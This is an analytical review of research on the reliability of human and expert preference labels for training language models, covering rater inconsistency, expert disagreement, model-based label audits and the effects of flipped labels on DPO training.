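Developers' reports give agreement rates but seldom explain why raters disagree, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A clearer definition can help a careful rater who misunderstood what the developer meant by "helpful", but not one who has never studied the subject. To distinguish such causes, researchers mostly look for cases where someone judged the same material twice, or have new judges, human or automatic, review existing labels.

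### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that discounts doubtful labels. They justify it partly by claiming that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in modern datasets may be "corrupted or inconsistent", a range they took from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). Gao and colleagues compiled a table of ten noise rates from earlier work, nine of which concern labels from AI judges or reward models. The only human entry is 19–37%, which they describe as the share of crowdworkers' preferences that are noisy, meaning that they contradict the truth as judged by, for example, a domain expert.

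That entry comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its 58 raters were mostly graduate students, not crowdworkers, and the researchers counted them as experts. The researchers measured how often two randomly chosen raters cast the same vote on a question, with ties either included or left out, and didn't check votes against a correct answer. The 19–37% is therefore probably the share of comparisons on which two raters differed.

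Some of those differences will be matters of taste. Where there is a right answer, two raters who each miss it independently only about 11% of the time will disagree on about 19% of questions. The disagreement rate also leaves out falsehoods that both raters believe, which are the errors an expert would be most useful for finding. The 20–40% range therefore doesn't measure how many of a developer's labels an expert would overturn.

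### Inattention and opinions made up on the spot

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why people judge a treatment with 90% survival differently from one with 10% mortality.

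In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference data have the same weakness, especially on questions of value. Most preference datasets can't be used to test this because nobody judges the same item twice. The researchers found two that allow a partial test: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot replies in their own conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

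In PRISM they found 44 cases where one rater had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases by what the rater had been looking at:

| Reading of the change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion to report | 25 | a routine reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion made up on the spot | 14 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
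| Inattention or confusion | 4 | a reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | a reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting is a matter of interpretation. Someone who drags a slider without reading leaves the same record as someone who reads "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and has no view of it. The researchers reject inattention as the main explanation because inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, but a person can pass a check and lose concentration later. Context may also explain some changes, since "You're welcome!" could deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad. The developer should stop asking about greetings if raters have no opinion about them, but needs better checks or shorter shifts if raters have stopped reading.

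The 44 cases don't show how often raters are inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper also reports overall rates, but they are hard to interpret. For PRISM, the main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs of ratings out of 683 (19.9%), while a robustness check at the same similarity cutoff reports 24,138 out of 43,933 (54.9%). The larger count probably includes many different replies to the same prompt, which a careful rater should score differently. The check pairs ratings by the similarity of their prompts, and the rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical.

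The overall PluriHarms inconsistency rate also includes some correct ratings. The paper used seven pairs of similar prompts and counted 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (35.7%) as inconsistent. But in four of the seven prompt pairs, one prompt was meant to be worse than the other, and by the paper's own classification, the rater had correctly scored the worse prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 cases.

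The other three pairs are the cleanest evidence in the paper because each contained the same request in different words. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 5% of the time for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, and 24% for two requests for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one of which a rater scored 100 and the other 0.

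The averages for the app questions were almost the same (48 and 49), so the individual swings cancelled out, as random errors do. The average for the reactor requests fell from 80 to 65, so the wording shifted ratings in one direction, and collecting more ratings would not have removed the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such swings as opinions made up on the spot. Some raters may instead have known too little about reactors to see that the two requests were equivalent.

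### Whether filtering removes noise or a kind of person

If inconsistent ratings are noise, a developer should exclude the raters who produce most of them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how that would affect the harm ratings in PluriHarms. Few items repeated, so they measured consistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores varied about as much within a theme as they would in a random sample. Most raters had ratios below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

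The less consistent half of the raters were more lenient, with harm scores averaging 13.2 points below those of the more consistent half. Across raters, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points. The abstract gives the shift from filtering as 13 points, which is the gap between the two halves.

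The paper also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones changed it on 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%. A flipped verdict shows that the two groups differ, but not which group is right.

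Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gap, although it could make raters look lenient. Someone who scores at random averages about 50, and so seems too permissive on very harmful prompts and too strict on harmless ones. The 14 prompts whose average scores the paper lists have a mean of 55. If they are typical, random scoring could produce a 13-point gap only if nearly everyone in the less consistent half were guessing, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that most raters were more orderly than chance.

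The measure may account for part of the pattern. If two people rate five prompts about cruelty to animals, from mild to graphic, one might score all five between 90 and 100, while the other gives 10, 25, 50, 70 and 90. The second person's scores vary far more within the theme, so they will tend to get a worse ratio unless their scores vary even more elsewhere, even though they may have read more carefully. A filter based on this ratio therefore favours people who condemn a whole topic over those who judge each prompt separately.

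Filtering on this measure therefore probably removes some noise, but also raters who are more lenient or draw finer distinctions. A model trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests. The removed raters would not stand out demographically, because age, politics, education and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among the 97 raters with enough data. A developer could test whether the leniency is a real opinion by showing the lenient raters the same prompts again and checking whether they repeat their low scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

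### Unclear criteria and the choice of format

Showing an item twice can't reveal a rater who consistently interprets the instructions in an unexpected way. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical, each may give the same answer every time, but they will still disagree with each other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much the form of the question affects judgments when the criterion is vague. They gave 33 students on a graduate computer-science course an hour of training, then had them judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, each with two answers. They deliberately left "quality" undefined. In one session, students rated answers one at a time from 1 to 5. In another, with the items reshuffled, they saw both answers together, chose A, B or neither, and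 recorded the size of the difference. Two students judged each item in both formats.

The experiment found no evidence that raters agree more when making pairwise choices than when giving single ratings, though many developers use pairwise choices on the theory that comparing is easier than scoring. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for pairwise choices that included strength of preference. When the researchers reduced both kinds of judgment to A, B or neither, two raters agreed on 54% of items with single ratings (kappa 0.38) and 59% with pairwise choices (kappa 0.40).

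The students also disagreed with themselves. A student's pairwise choice matched the preference implied by their own single ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed in the pairwise format. Most of these mismatches were between a preference and no preference. Students chose A in one format and B in the other on 12% of items, while two different students chose opposite answers on 19% of items in the pairwise format.

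Items that divided people in one format usually didn't divide them in the other. The overlap between the two sets of divisive items was 0.25, and the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was 0.2. These results suggest that a developer couldn't remove most of the disagreement by deleting a fixed set of a few hundred impossible items, and would have to look for different ones each time it changed the question. Deleting the most disputed 10–12% of items raised the kappas to 0.70 and above, but removing disputed items always raises agreement.

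The study can't show which format gives better training data, because the researchers compared raters only with each other, not with expert answers. Raters might agree more under one format just because it encourages them to rely on the same shallow cue. The instructions were also deliberately vague, and one format might do better with a precise rubric.

### Lack of knowledge and the cues that replace it

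Comparing ordinary users' votes with those of experts gives some idea of how much a lack of knowledge reduces raters' reliability. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the voting site of that name, compares users' votes with the judgments of two experts on 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, or GPT-3.5-Turbo. In the contests with Llama, users agreed with the two experts 73% and 78% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 90% of the time. In the contests with GPT-3.5, users agreed with the experts 74% and 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

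The researchers attribute the gap between users and experts mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. This explanation fits the Llama contests, where users probably had more factual errors to overlook. It fits the GPT-3.5 contests less well, since one expert agreed with the users more often than with the other expert. With so few contests, differences of several points may be due to chance. All three models date from 2023, and users may find factual errors in current models harder to notice.

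Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a much larger effect of reasoning ability. They gave participants a test of rational thinking, then asked them twice to mark the same GPT-4 answers as right or wrong. High scorers repeated 92% of their judgments, and low scorers repeated 45%. The experiment is too weak to rely on. It had ten participants, and the paper doesn't give the size of either group. One doctoral student supplied all the correct answers. The results also mention "legal experts", but the method description doesn't. The low scorers' 45% is also below the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin for every answer.

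Raters who can't check an answer's content may instead rely on its length, its confidence or its agreement with the user. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024), a workshop paper, bases this argument on reward models, which often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness. The paper attributes this to gaps in raters' knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases.

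The evidence is indirect because it comes from reward models, not raters, though for length there is a direct estimate that always choosing the longest answer reproduces about 57% of human labels. For confidence, the case rests more on reasoning about which cues an unsure rater can use than on measurements of raters. The workshop paper proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry formula for how likely a rater is to judge a given item well. In the paper's test with unreliable feedback, this adjustment gave factual accuracy more weight, but it requires some estimate of what each rater knows.

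### Raters who consult a language model

Raters who don't know an answer or are bored can now hide it by asking a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. The more experienced researchers have probably run more studies, and may also be better at noticing such answers.

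These are shares of researchers who had noticed at least one case, so they don't show how many crowdworkers use models. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Self-reports probably understate model use, since many platforms' customers forbid it. Nine respondents to this survey (6%) said they had used generative AI for some of their answers.

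The 44 researchers relied on weak signs to detect AI use. Twenty-eight mentioned a style that resembled AI writing, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion, and 14 had seen very similar answers from different workers. Only five used automated detectors, which become much less reliable when someone paraphrases the text. Nine had the clearest evidence, an admission from the worker. Nearly all of the 44 had expected workers to use AI, and about three quarters of those had taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or disabling copy and paste. These precautions didn't prevent AI use in their studies, but researchers whose precautions worked completely would not be among the 44.

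This evidence concerns written answers. Nobody in the survey measured how often raters use a model to choose between two answers, a task with different incentives. A careless worker can click at random faster than they can paste two long answers into a chatbot. But a worker who worries about failing a gold question, or wants to do well on an unfamiliar subject, has a good reason to ask the chatbot, and most of the signs on the researchers' list would then be absent.

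If careless raters copied the same chatbot instead of answering at random, average accuracy might rise, because the chatbot is often right. But they would all repeat its mistakes, so systematic errors would replace random ones. The developer would also be paying human wages for labels it could have generated itself.

### Models as auditors of human labels

Some researchers use models openly, to find the mistakes that people have made. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, took eight reward models that scored highly on RewardBench and compared their verdicts with the human labels in Anthropic's dataset. They called the eight a committee of "gold" reward models, and counted how many sided with the rater:

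| Models agreeing with the human label | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| none | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 37.2% |
| all 8 | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that more than 25% of the dataset was highly unreliable. To learn why, they sampled 40 pairs from each of the four rows and had three people judge all 160 again. The three could answer that both replies were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices.

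The explanations revealed six problems. Four concern the human judgment: mislabelling, questions that depend on the user's taste, different criteria for a good answer, and different thresholds for applying the same criterion. The other two concern the answers themselves, where both were harmful, or both were wrong or irrelevant. How common each problem was depended on the kind of case. Where the three new judges disagreed with one another, different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) and matters of taste (28%) accounted for nearly all the disagreement, and mislabelling for only 2%.

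Yeh and colleagues found that mislabelling was the main cause, at 64%, in cases where all eight models and most of the new judges opposed the original label. In one pair that every model opposed, a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that proposed a bed and toys. Even if the 64% held for every label that all eight models opposed, whether or not most of the new judges agreed, those errors would make up 4.5% of the dataset (0.64 × 7.1%). Other groups contain errors too, but 4.5% is far below 25%.

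A model's disagreement with a human label is most likely to signal a human error when all the models agree. The more models agreed with the original label, the more often the new judges did too, so the committee's votes are some evidence of whether a label is right. However, the eight models split on 56% of the pairs, so some of them must have contradicted the right answer. The models also could not answer "both are bad", which the new judges often did in the harmlessness part of the data. In that part, 39% of labels fell in the first two rows, compared with 21% in the helpfulness part. Many of those labels were a forced choice between two bad replies, and a developer gains little by reversing them.

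The original raters had also written the conversations, so a disagreement between a rater and the model may reflect information that only the rater had.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend test a version of that idea on users' mid-conversation corrections, which they had collected automatically in 2024. They had one model revise a flawed answer twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Another model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

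In the first part of the study, a model planted flaws in 500 good answers, altering them in four ways each, for example by swapping cause and effect or by deleting the condition that keeps a database command from erasing every record. The same model wrote the feedback, so this part involved no real users. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) fixed 86% of the errors without feedback and 96% with it. A small one (Qwen3-8B) fixed 43% without feedback and 78% with it.

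The researchers then picked out the cases where only the revision made with feedback had removed the error. A judge should always prefer that revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model that served as judge, did so 81% of the time for the small model's revisions but only 55% for the large model's. Presumably the large model's failed revisions were better written, and their errors were harder to see.

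On 1,000 pieces of real feedback, the large model resolved 89% of the users' complaints when it was given them and 70% when it wasn't. The small model resolved 53% and 26%, respectively. When only the revision made with feedback resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge could also declare a tie, so choosing at random would have favored that revision about a third of the time.

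The results with real users are less reliable than those with planted errors. A model first removed about half of the feedback because it reflected personal preferences, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. A model also classified each complaint as resolved or unresolved, and when people checked 63 of these classifications, agreement was weak (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors). Revisions counted as successful if they addressed the complaint, which favours revisions written in response to it, even when the user was mistaken.

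In a further test with the planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one had fixed the error. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error unaided, and 72% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix it. This is the most relevant result for anyone who audits human labels with models, because a committee of similar models would share some of these weaknesses and be more likely to mark a correct human label as a mistake on such items.

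## Studies of whether experts agree with one another

A developer who can trust neither raters nor models to recognise a right answer can ask an expert, but the expert's verdict settles the matter only if other experts would agree. How often experts agree depends largely on the task. Programmers who disagree about a piece of code can test it by running it, but psychiatrists have no similar test for a comforting reply. Researchers have mostly studied experts who answer exam questions or score single answers, and seldom those who review preference labels, so most of their results apply only indirectly to quality control.

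### Questions with a right answer

GPQA, a test published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered only 34% correctly, although they could search the whole web and spent over 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

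For a rough estimate of what this means for preference labels, suppose that everyone either knew an answer or guessed at random among the four options. The non-experts would then have known 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. Choosing between one right and one wrong answer, the non-experts would be correct 56% of the time and the experts 77%. An expert with that accuracy, checking labels alone, would reject nearly one in four correct labels. Real accuracy could be higher or lower, because the wrong options were written to be tempting and because a rater sees written-out answers, whose reasoning may help or mislead.

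A developer can get a more reliable standard by keeping only questions on which experts agree. The GPQA researchers did this for a subset called Diamond, which has 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 specialists, most with PhDs, review the subset, and marked seven questions as unreliable because the specialists disagreed with the question's author. That is under 4%, but the specialists were reading solutions drafted from the author's explanation, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had answered unaided.

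*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for errors without using experts, by finding questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the official one. It flagged six of 165 Diamond questions. Nobody has shown that these are errors, and the models may have chosen the same plausible wrong option.

GPT-4 answered 39% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly when the test came out. By September 2026, the best model in Vals AI's ranking for the test had reached 95%, and the company had stopped running it on new models. An expert checking a current model's answers to such questions may well be less accurate than the model.

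### Mistakes in expert-written answer keys

Experts also make mistakes when they write the answers themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many subjects. Its reviewers were supposed to check that each answer made sense, but under the instructions they could skip this check if they lacked the knowledge or if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

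Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, re-examined the whole set. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several language models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts reviewed the results. Two separate groups of specialists then proposed repairs for the faulty items, and the team's experts decided on the final versions. Of the items, 668 (27%) needed no changes, 1,143 (46%) needed revision, and 689 (28%) remained uncertain, for reasons including missing expertise and unresolved disagreement.

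The 46% overstates how many questions or answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the explanation. For most models, the score gain on the full set was about 26% of the gain on items with a revised question or answer, so those items probably made up about a quarter of the text-only questions. The revisions may also be biased, because the experts could see the models' answers and the team works for Alibaba, which develops some of the models it tested. The gain of 30 to 40 points on revised items may therefore partly reflect experts deferring to the models.

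Some of the corrections also depend on how the question is interpreted. One question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it, and asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly under 100%, because hardware rounding makes the two runs differ. The revised answer is exactly 100%, as the theory predicts. The experts disagreed about whether the question was about the algorithm in theory or how it runs on real hardware.

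Benchmarks other than *Humanity's Last Exam* also contain errors. An audit of FrontierMath, a well-known set of advanced mathematics problems, fixed errors in 42% of them (Backlist, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, relaying posts from the research group Epoch AI). The corrections raised models' scores but left their ranking much the same. One review may not catch every error. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert who followed up statistical warning signs found 16 invalid questions that an earlier revision had missed, although this expert also looked for grading faults, which the earlier reviewers had not considered.

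### Programmers, doctors and lawyers

Recchia and colleagues also had professionals judge work by language models. For each of about 650 programming problems, two programmers independently decided whether a solution worked and had to supply inputs on which it succeeded or failed. They disagreed with each other or with the researchers' assessment on only 32 problems (5%), and a university lecturer in computer science settled those cases.

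Clinicians did much worse against an answer key. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions from a US medical exam, with web access and a median of 29 minutes per question. A medical resident answered all of the questions and matched the official answer 52% of the time. The other clinicians, mostly British general practitioners, divided the same questions among themselves, and their match rates ranged from 51% to 59%. On 97 questions, neither clinician matched the official answer.

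These figures are weak evidence of how often clinicians are wrong in general, because the researchers picked questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong according to the answer key. Such questions are more likely to be hard, but also more likely to have a wrong answer in the key. Some British clinicians may also have given answers that are right in Britain but wrong in the United States.

The clinicians also saw GPT-4's answer before giving their own, which may have influenced them. On the first 149 questions, the resident agreed with GPT-4 69% of the time and with the official answer 46%. The researchers then told the clinicians that the model did poorly on these questions. On the remaining 170, the resident agreed with GPT-4 and with the official answer equally often, 58% of the time. The other clinicians' rates hardly changed, and the later questions may have been different. Still, a developer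 who wants an independent check should probably have the expert answer before seeing the model's answer.

In law and surgery, the reviewers read model-written arguments sentence by sentence and marked anything illogical, untrue or misleading. For 17% of the sentences on contract law and 23% of those on evidence law, exactly one of the three attorneys marked a problem. The two doctors disagreed on 20% of the sentences about surgery. If both doctors marked problems equally often, their kappa would be about 0.56.

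### Experts and non-experts on the same answers

The gap between experts and non-experts depends on what they judge. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports agreement on machine-written summaries scored by both experts and MTurk workers. The experts agreed well with one another on whether a summary was consistent with its source (Krippendorff's alpha 0.798), which they could check against the text, but much less on whether it had picked out the relevant points (0.398). Agreement between experts and MTurk workers never exceeded 0.247. The paper attributes this to different ways of judging, but random error by the workers could also produce agreement this low.

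*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares experts and laypeople on emotional support from chatbots. Two experts agreed closely on how far a reply soothed the user (weighted kappa 0.80) and how far it reframed the problem (0.69). Pairs of laypeople reached intraclass correlations of only 0.27 and 0.26. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, and the expert figures come from a much smaller set of replies. Still, the expert results suggest that specialists can agree about emotional support when they describe what a reply does rather than judge how good it is.

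Non-experts may also want qualities that conflict with accuracy, such as clarity. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate and complete, so raters who prefer clearer answers could steer a model towards less accurate ones. But laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when the physicians had rated them more accurate. The sample is too small to show which pattern is typical.

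### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In mental health there is usually no answer key. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, addiction and ADHD. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages.

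Three certified psychiatrists scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written which answer. This produced 1,080 sets of ratings. They used a shared rubric that described every point on every scale, and had spent 90 minutes beforehand discussing it and scoring practice examples. The intraclass correlations were nevertheless low:

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
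|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Correctness, for which a developer would most want an expert, reached only 0.204.

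Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their table shows slightly more disagreement about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation, which measures the spread of the scores in points, was 0.602 for those answers, 0.598 for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The 0.137-point gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale. With so many categories to compare, chance could explain more of it than the reported p-value of 0.022 suggests.

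The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes to find out why they disagreed. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat, and B's scores averaged 3.76. C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores, averaging 3.64. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different but coherent clinical approaches, and that averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

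Their main example is the scale for boundaries and disclaimers. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 and explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The researchers regard this as a conflict of values that calibration can't resolve.

The rubric may have caused some of this disagreement, however. It reserves a 4 for answers that clearly state the chatbot's role and a 2 for answers that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that has no disclaimer but only recommends seeing a doctor fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Asking about the two separately might have removed much of the disagreement, and the developer could then have decided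 whether a disclaimer is necessary.

A more serious problem is that the paper's reading of the harm scores conflicts with its own rubric. According to the paper, C considered the answers the most dangerous, with averages of 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. But the rubric in the appendix defines 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C followed it, C saw almost no danger, which would contradict the paper's picture of C as consistently stricter.

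Preference labels would also hide some of the disagreement, because a psychiatrist who scores everything one point lower than a colleague would give the same labels. The intraclass correlation in the table and Krippendorff's alpha, which was −0.203 for boundaries, both count that one-point difference as disagreement. The negative alpha must come from differences in strictness, because the intraclass correlation for the same scale is slightly positive, which means the psychiatrists' scores tended, very weakly, to rise and fall together. The paper instead interprets the negative value as a sign that some psychiatrists scored an answer low when others scored it high.

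Experts can also disagree when choosing between two answers. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with each expert judging one pair. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on the better report only 58% of the time. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the figure is well below the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, who judged easier material.

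Three psychiatrists are enough to show that trained, calibrated specialists can fail to provide a common standard, but too few to show how psychiatrists in general would differ. Each clinical approach had only one representative, so the study can't separate the approach from that person's habits. All three trained in the United States. The narrow confidence intervals presumably reflect uncertainty about the answers in the sample and don't account for the choice of psychiatrists. No one scored the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement may come from unstable opinions, as found among non-experts. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

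### Rubrics, panels and adjudication

A more specific rubric is the most obvious remedy for disagreement, but agreement can remain modest even with one. HealthBench, a large test of medical answers by language models, asks physicians whether an answer meets a given criterion, yes or no. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they answered yes 77% of the time, this corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.36.

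Personal strictness, which divided the psychiatrists, contributed little to disagreement here. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their answers, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Experts can evidently agree on whether an answer handles an open medical question well, perhaps because the criterion often concerns whether the answer admits the uncertainty.

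A developer can therefore reduce disagreement by giving the expert the whole conversation and whatever it knows about the user. The gain may be limited, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Further training also has limits: in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts who scored people's conflict resolution and project management in conversations reached kappas of only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

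Another remedy is to ask several experts and average their scores. Across the psychiatrists' eight scales, the intraclass correlation was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. By the same formula, a developer would need eleven psychiatrists per answer to reach 0.8, and 42 to reach it on the boundaries scale. Even then, the average would only be a stable measure of professional opinion, which can be wrong. Calling in a second expert only for contentious cases would be cheaper, but Borgohain and Mariathas could barely predict which cases those were. Their best predictor, which used features such as the length of the answer, scored 0.58, where guessing would score 0.5.

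Experts can also discuss their differences or let a senior colleague decide. This worked for the programmers, and OpenAI's researchers settled most of their disagreements over summaries by talking. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would help in psychiatry, because one side would have to abandon a defensible approach, and long discussion may produce conformity. A developer could test this by recording each expert's verdict before and after the discussion, and the reason for any change. The reasons would help distinguish corrected mistakes, such as overlooking a drug interaction, from deference to a senior colleague, which may only hide a disagreement.

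Jafari and colleagues suggest keeping the disagreement between experts, because averaging their scores loses information. Experts would state their clinical approach before they begin, developers would store the scores separately for each approach, and wide disagreement would trigger more cautious behaviour or human review. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. A general chatbot can't do that as easily, because anyone might be writing to it. It still has to give each user one answer, so someone must choose between the approaches or combine them.

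### What an expert can verify

An expert can verify a label when another expert could check the reason for it, such as a program failing a test, a dose exceeding the recommended maximum, or a summary contradicting its source. The errors in *Humanity's Last Exam* show that such checks still take time and often a second person. When the reason is that an answer is too cautious, too cold or too vague about its limits, an expert can contest the label with a well-informed opinion, but an equally qualified colleague may agree with the rater.

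Many preference labels involve both kinds of reason. An expert can show that the preferred answer contains a factual error, but whether the error outweighs the answer's other merits depends on the developer's instructions, as it did for InstructGPT's raters. Developers should therefore ask experts to name the fault in an answer as well as the answer they prefer. If an expert reverses a label without naming a fault that others can confirm, the reversal is only another opinion, and counting it as a correction would make careful raters appear to have made mistakes.

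## Training experiments with faulty labels

If neither raters nor experts can supply perfect labels, a developer needs to know how much wrong labels harm the trained model. Researchers can measure this by reversing a known share of the labels in a dataset, training a model on the altered dataset, and comparing it with a model trained on the original labels.

### Random flips

Later papers often cite an experiment that Gao and colleagues at Google published in 2024. It covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying to users in Anthropic's conversations. For each prompt, T5-Large, a model with only 770 million parameters, generated eight answers, which the researchers randomly paired. A much larger T5 model, trained on the human preference labels for the same task, then scored the answers, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth.

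They corrupted these verdicts in three ways: by reversing a fixed share at random, by making reversals more likely when the two scores were close (as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for human raters), and by adding random errors to the scores before comparing them. They then trained T5-Large on the corrupted labels with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which the larger model scored the trained model's answer above one from before preference training.

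When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong, and it made the model worse only at 50%. The abstract mentions only the 30-point loss, and Cao and colleagues cite a loss of that size without adding that it applies only to data already close to random.

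The commitment model, in which the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/η², suggests a curve of this shape. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% lowers η from 0.8 to 0.6, which a developer can offset with about 1.8 times as many labels. Raising the noise from 40% to 45% lowers η from 0.2 to 0.1, which takes about four times as many. At 50% noise, η is zero and no number of labels is enough.

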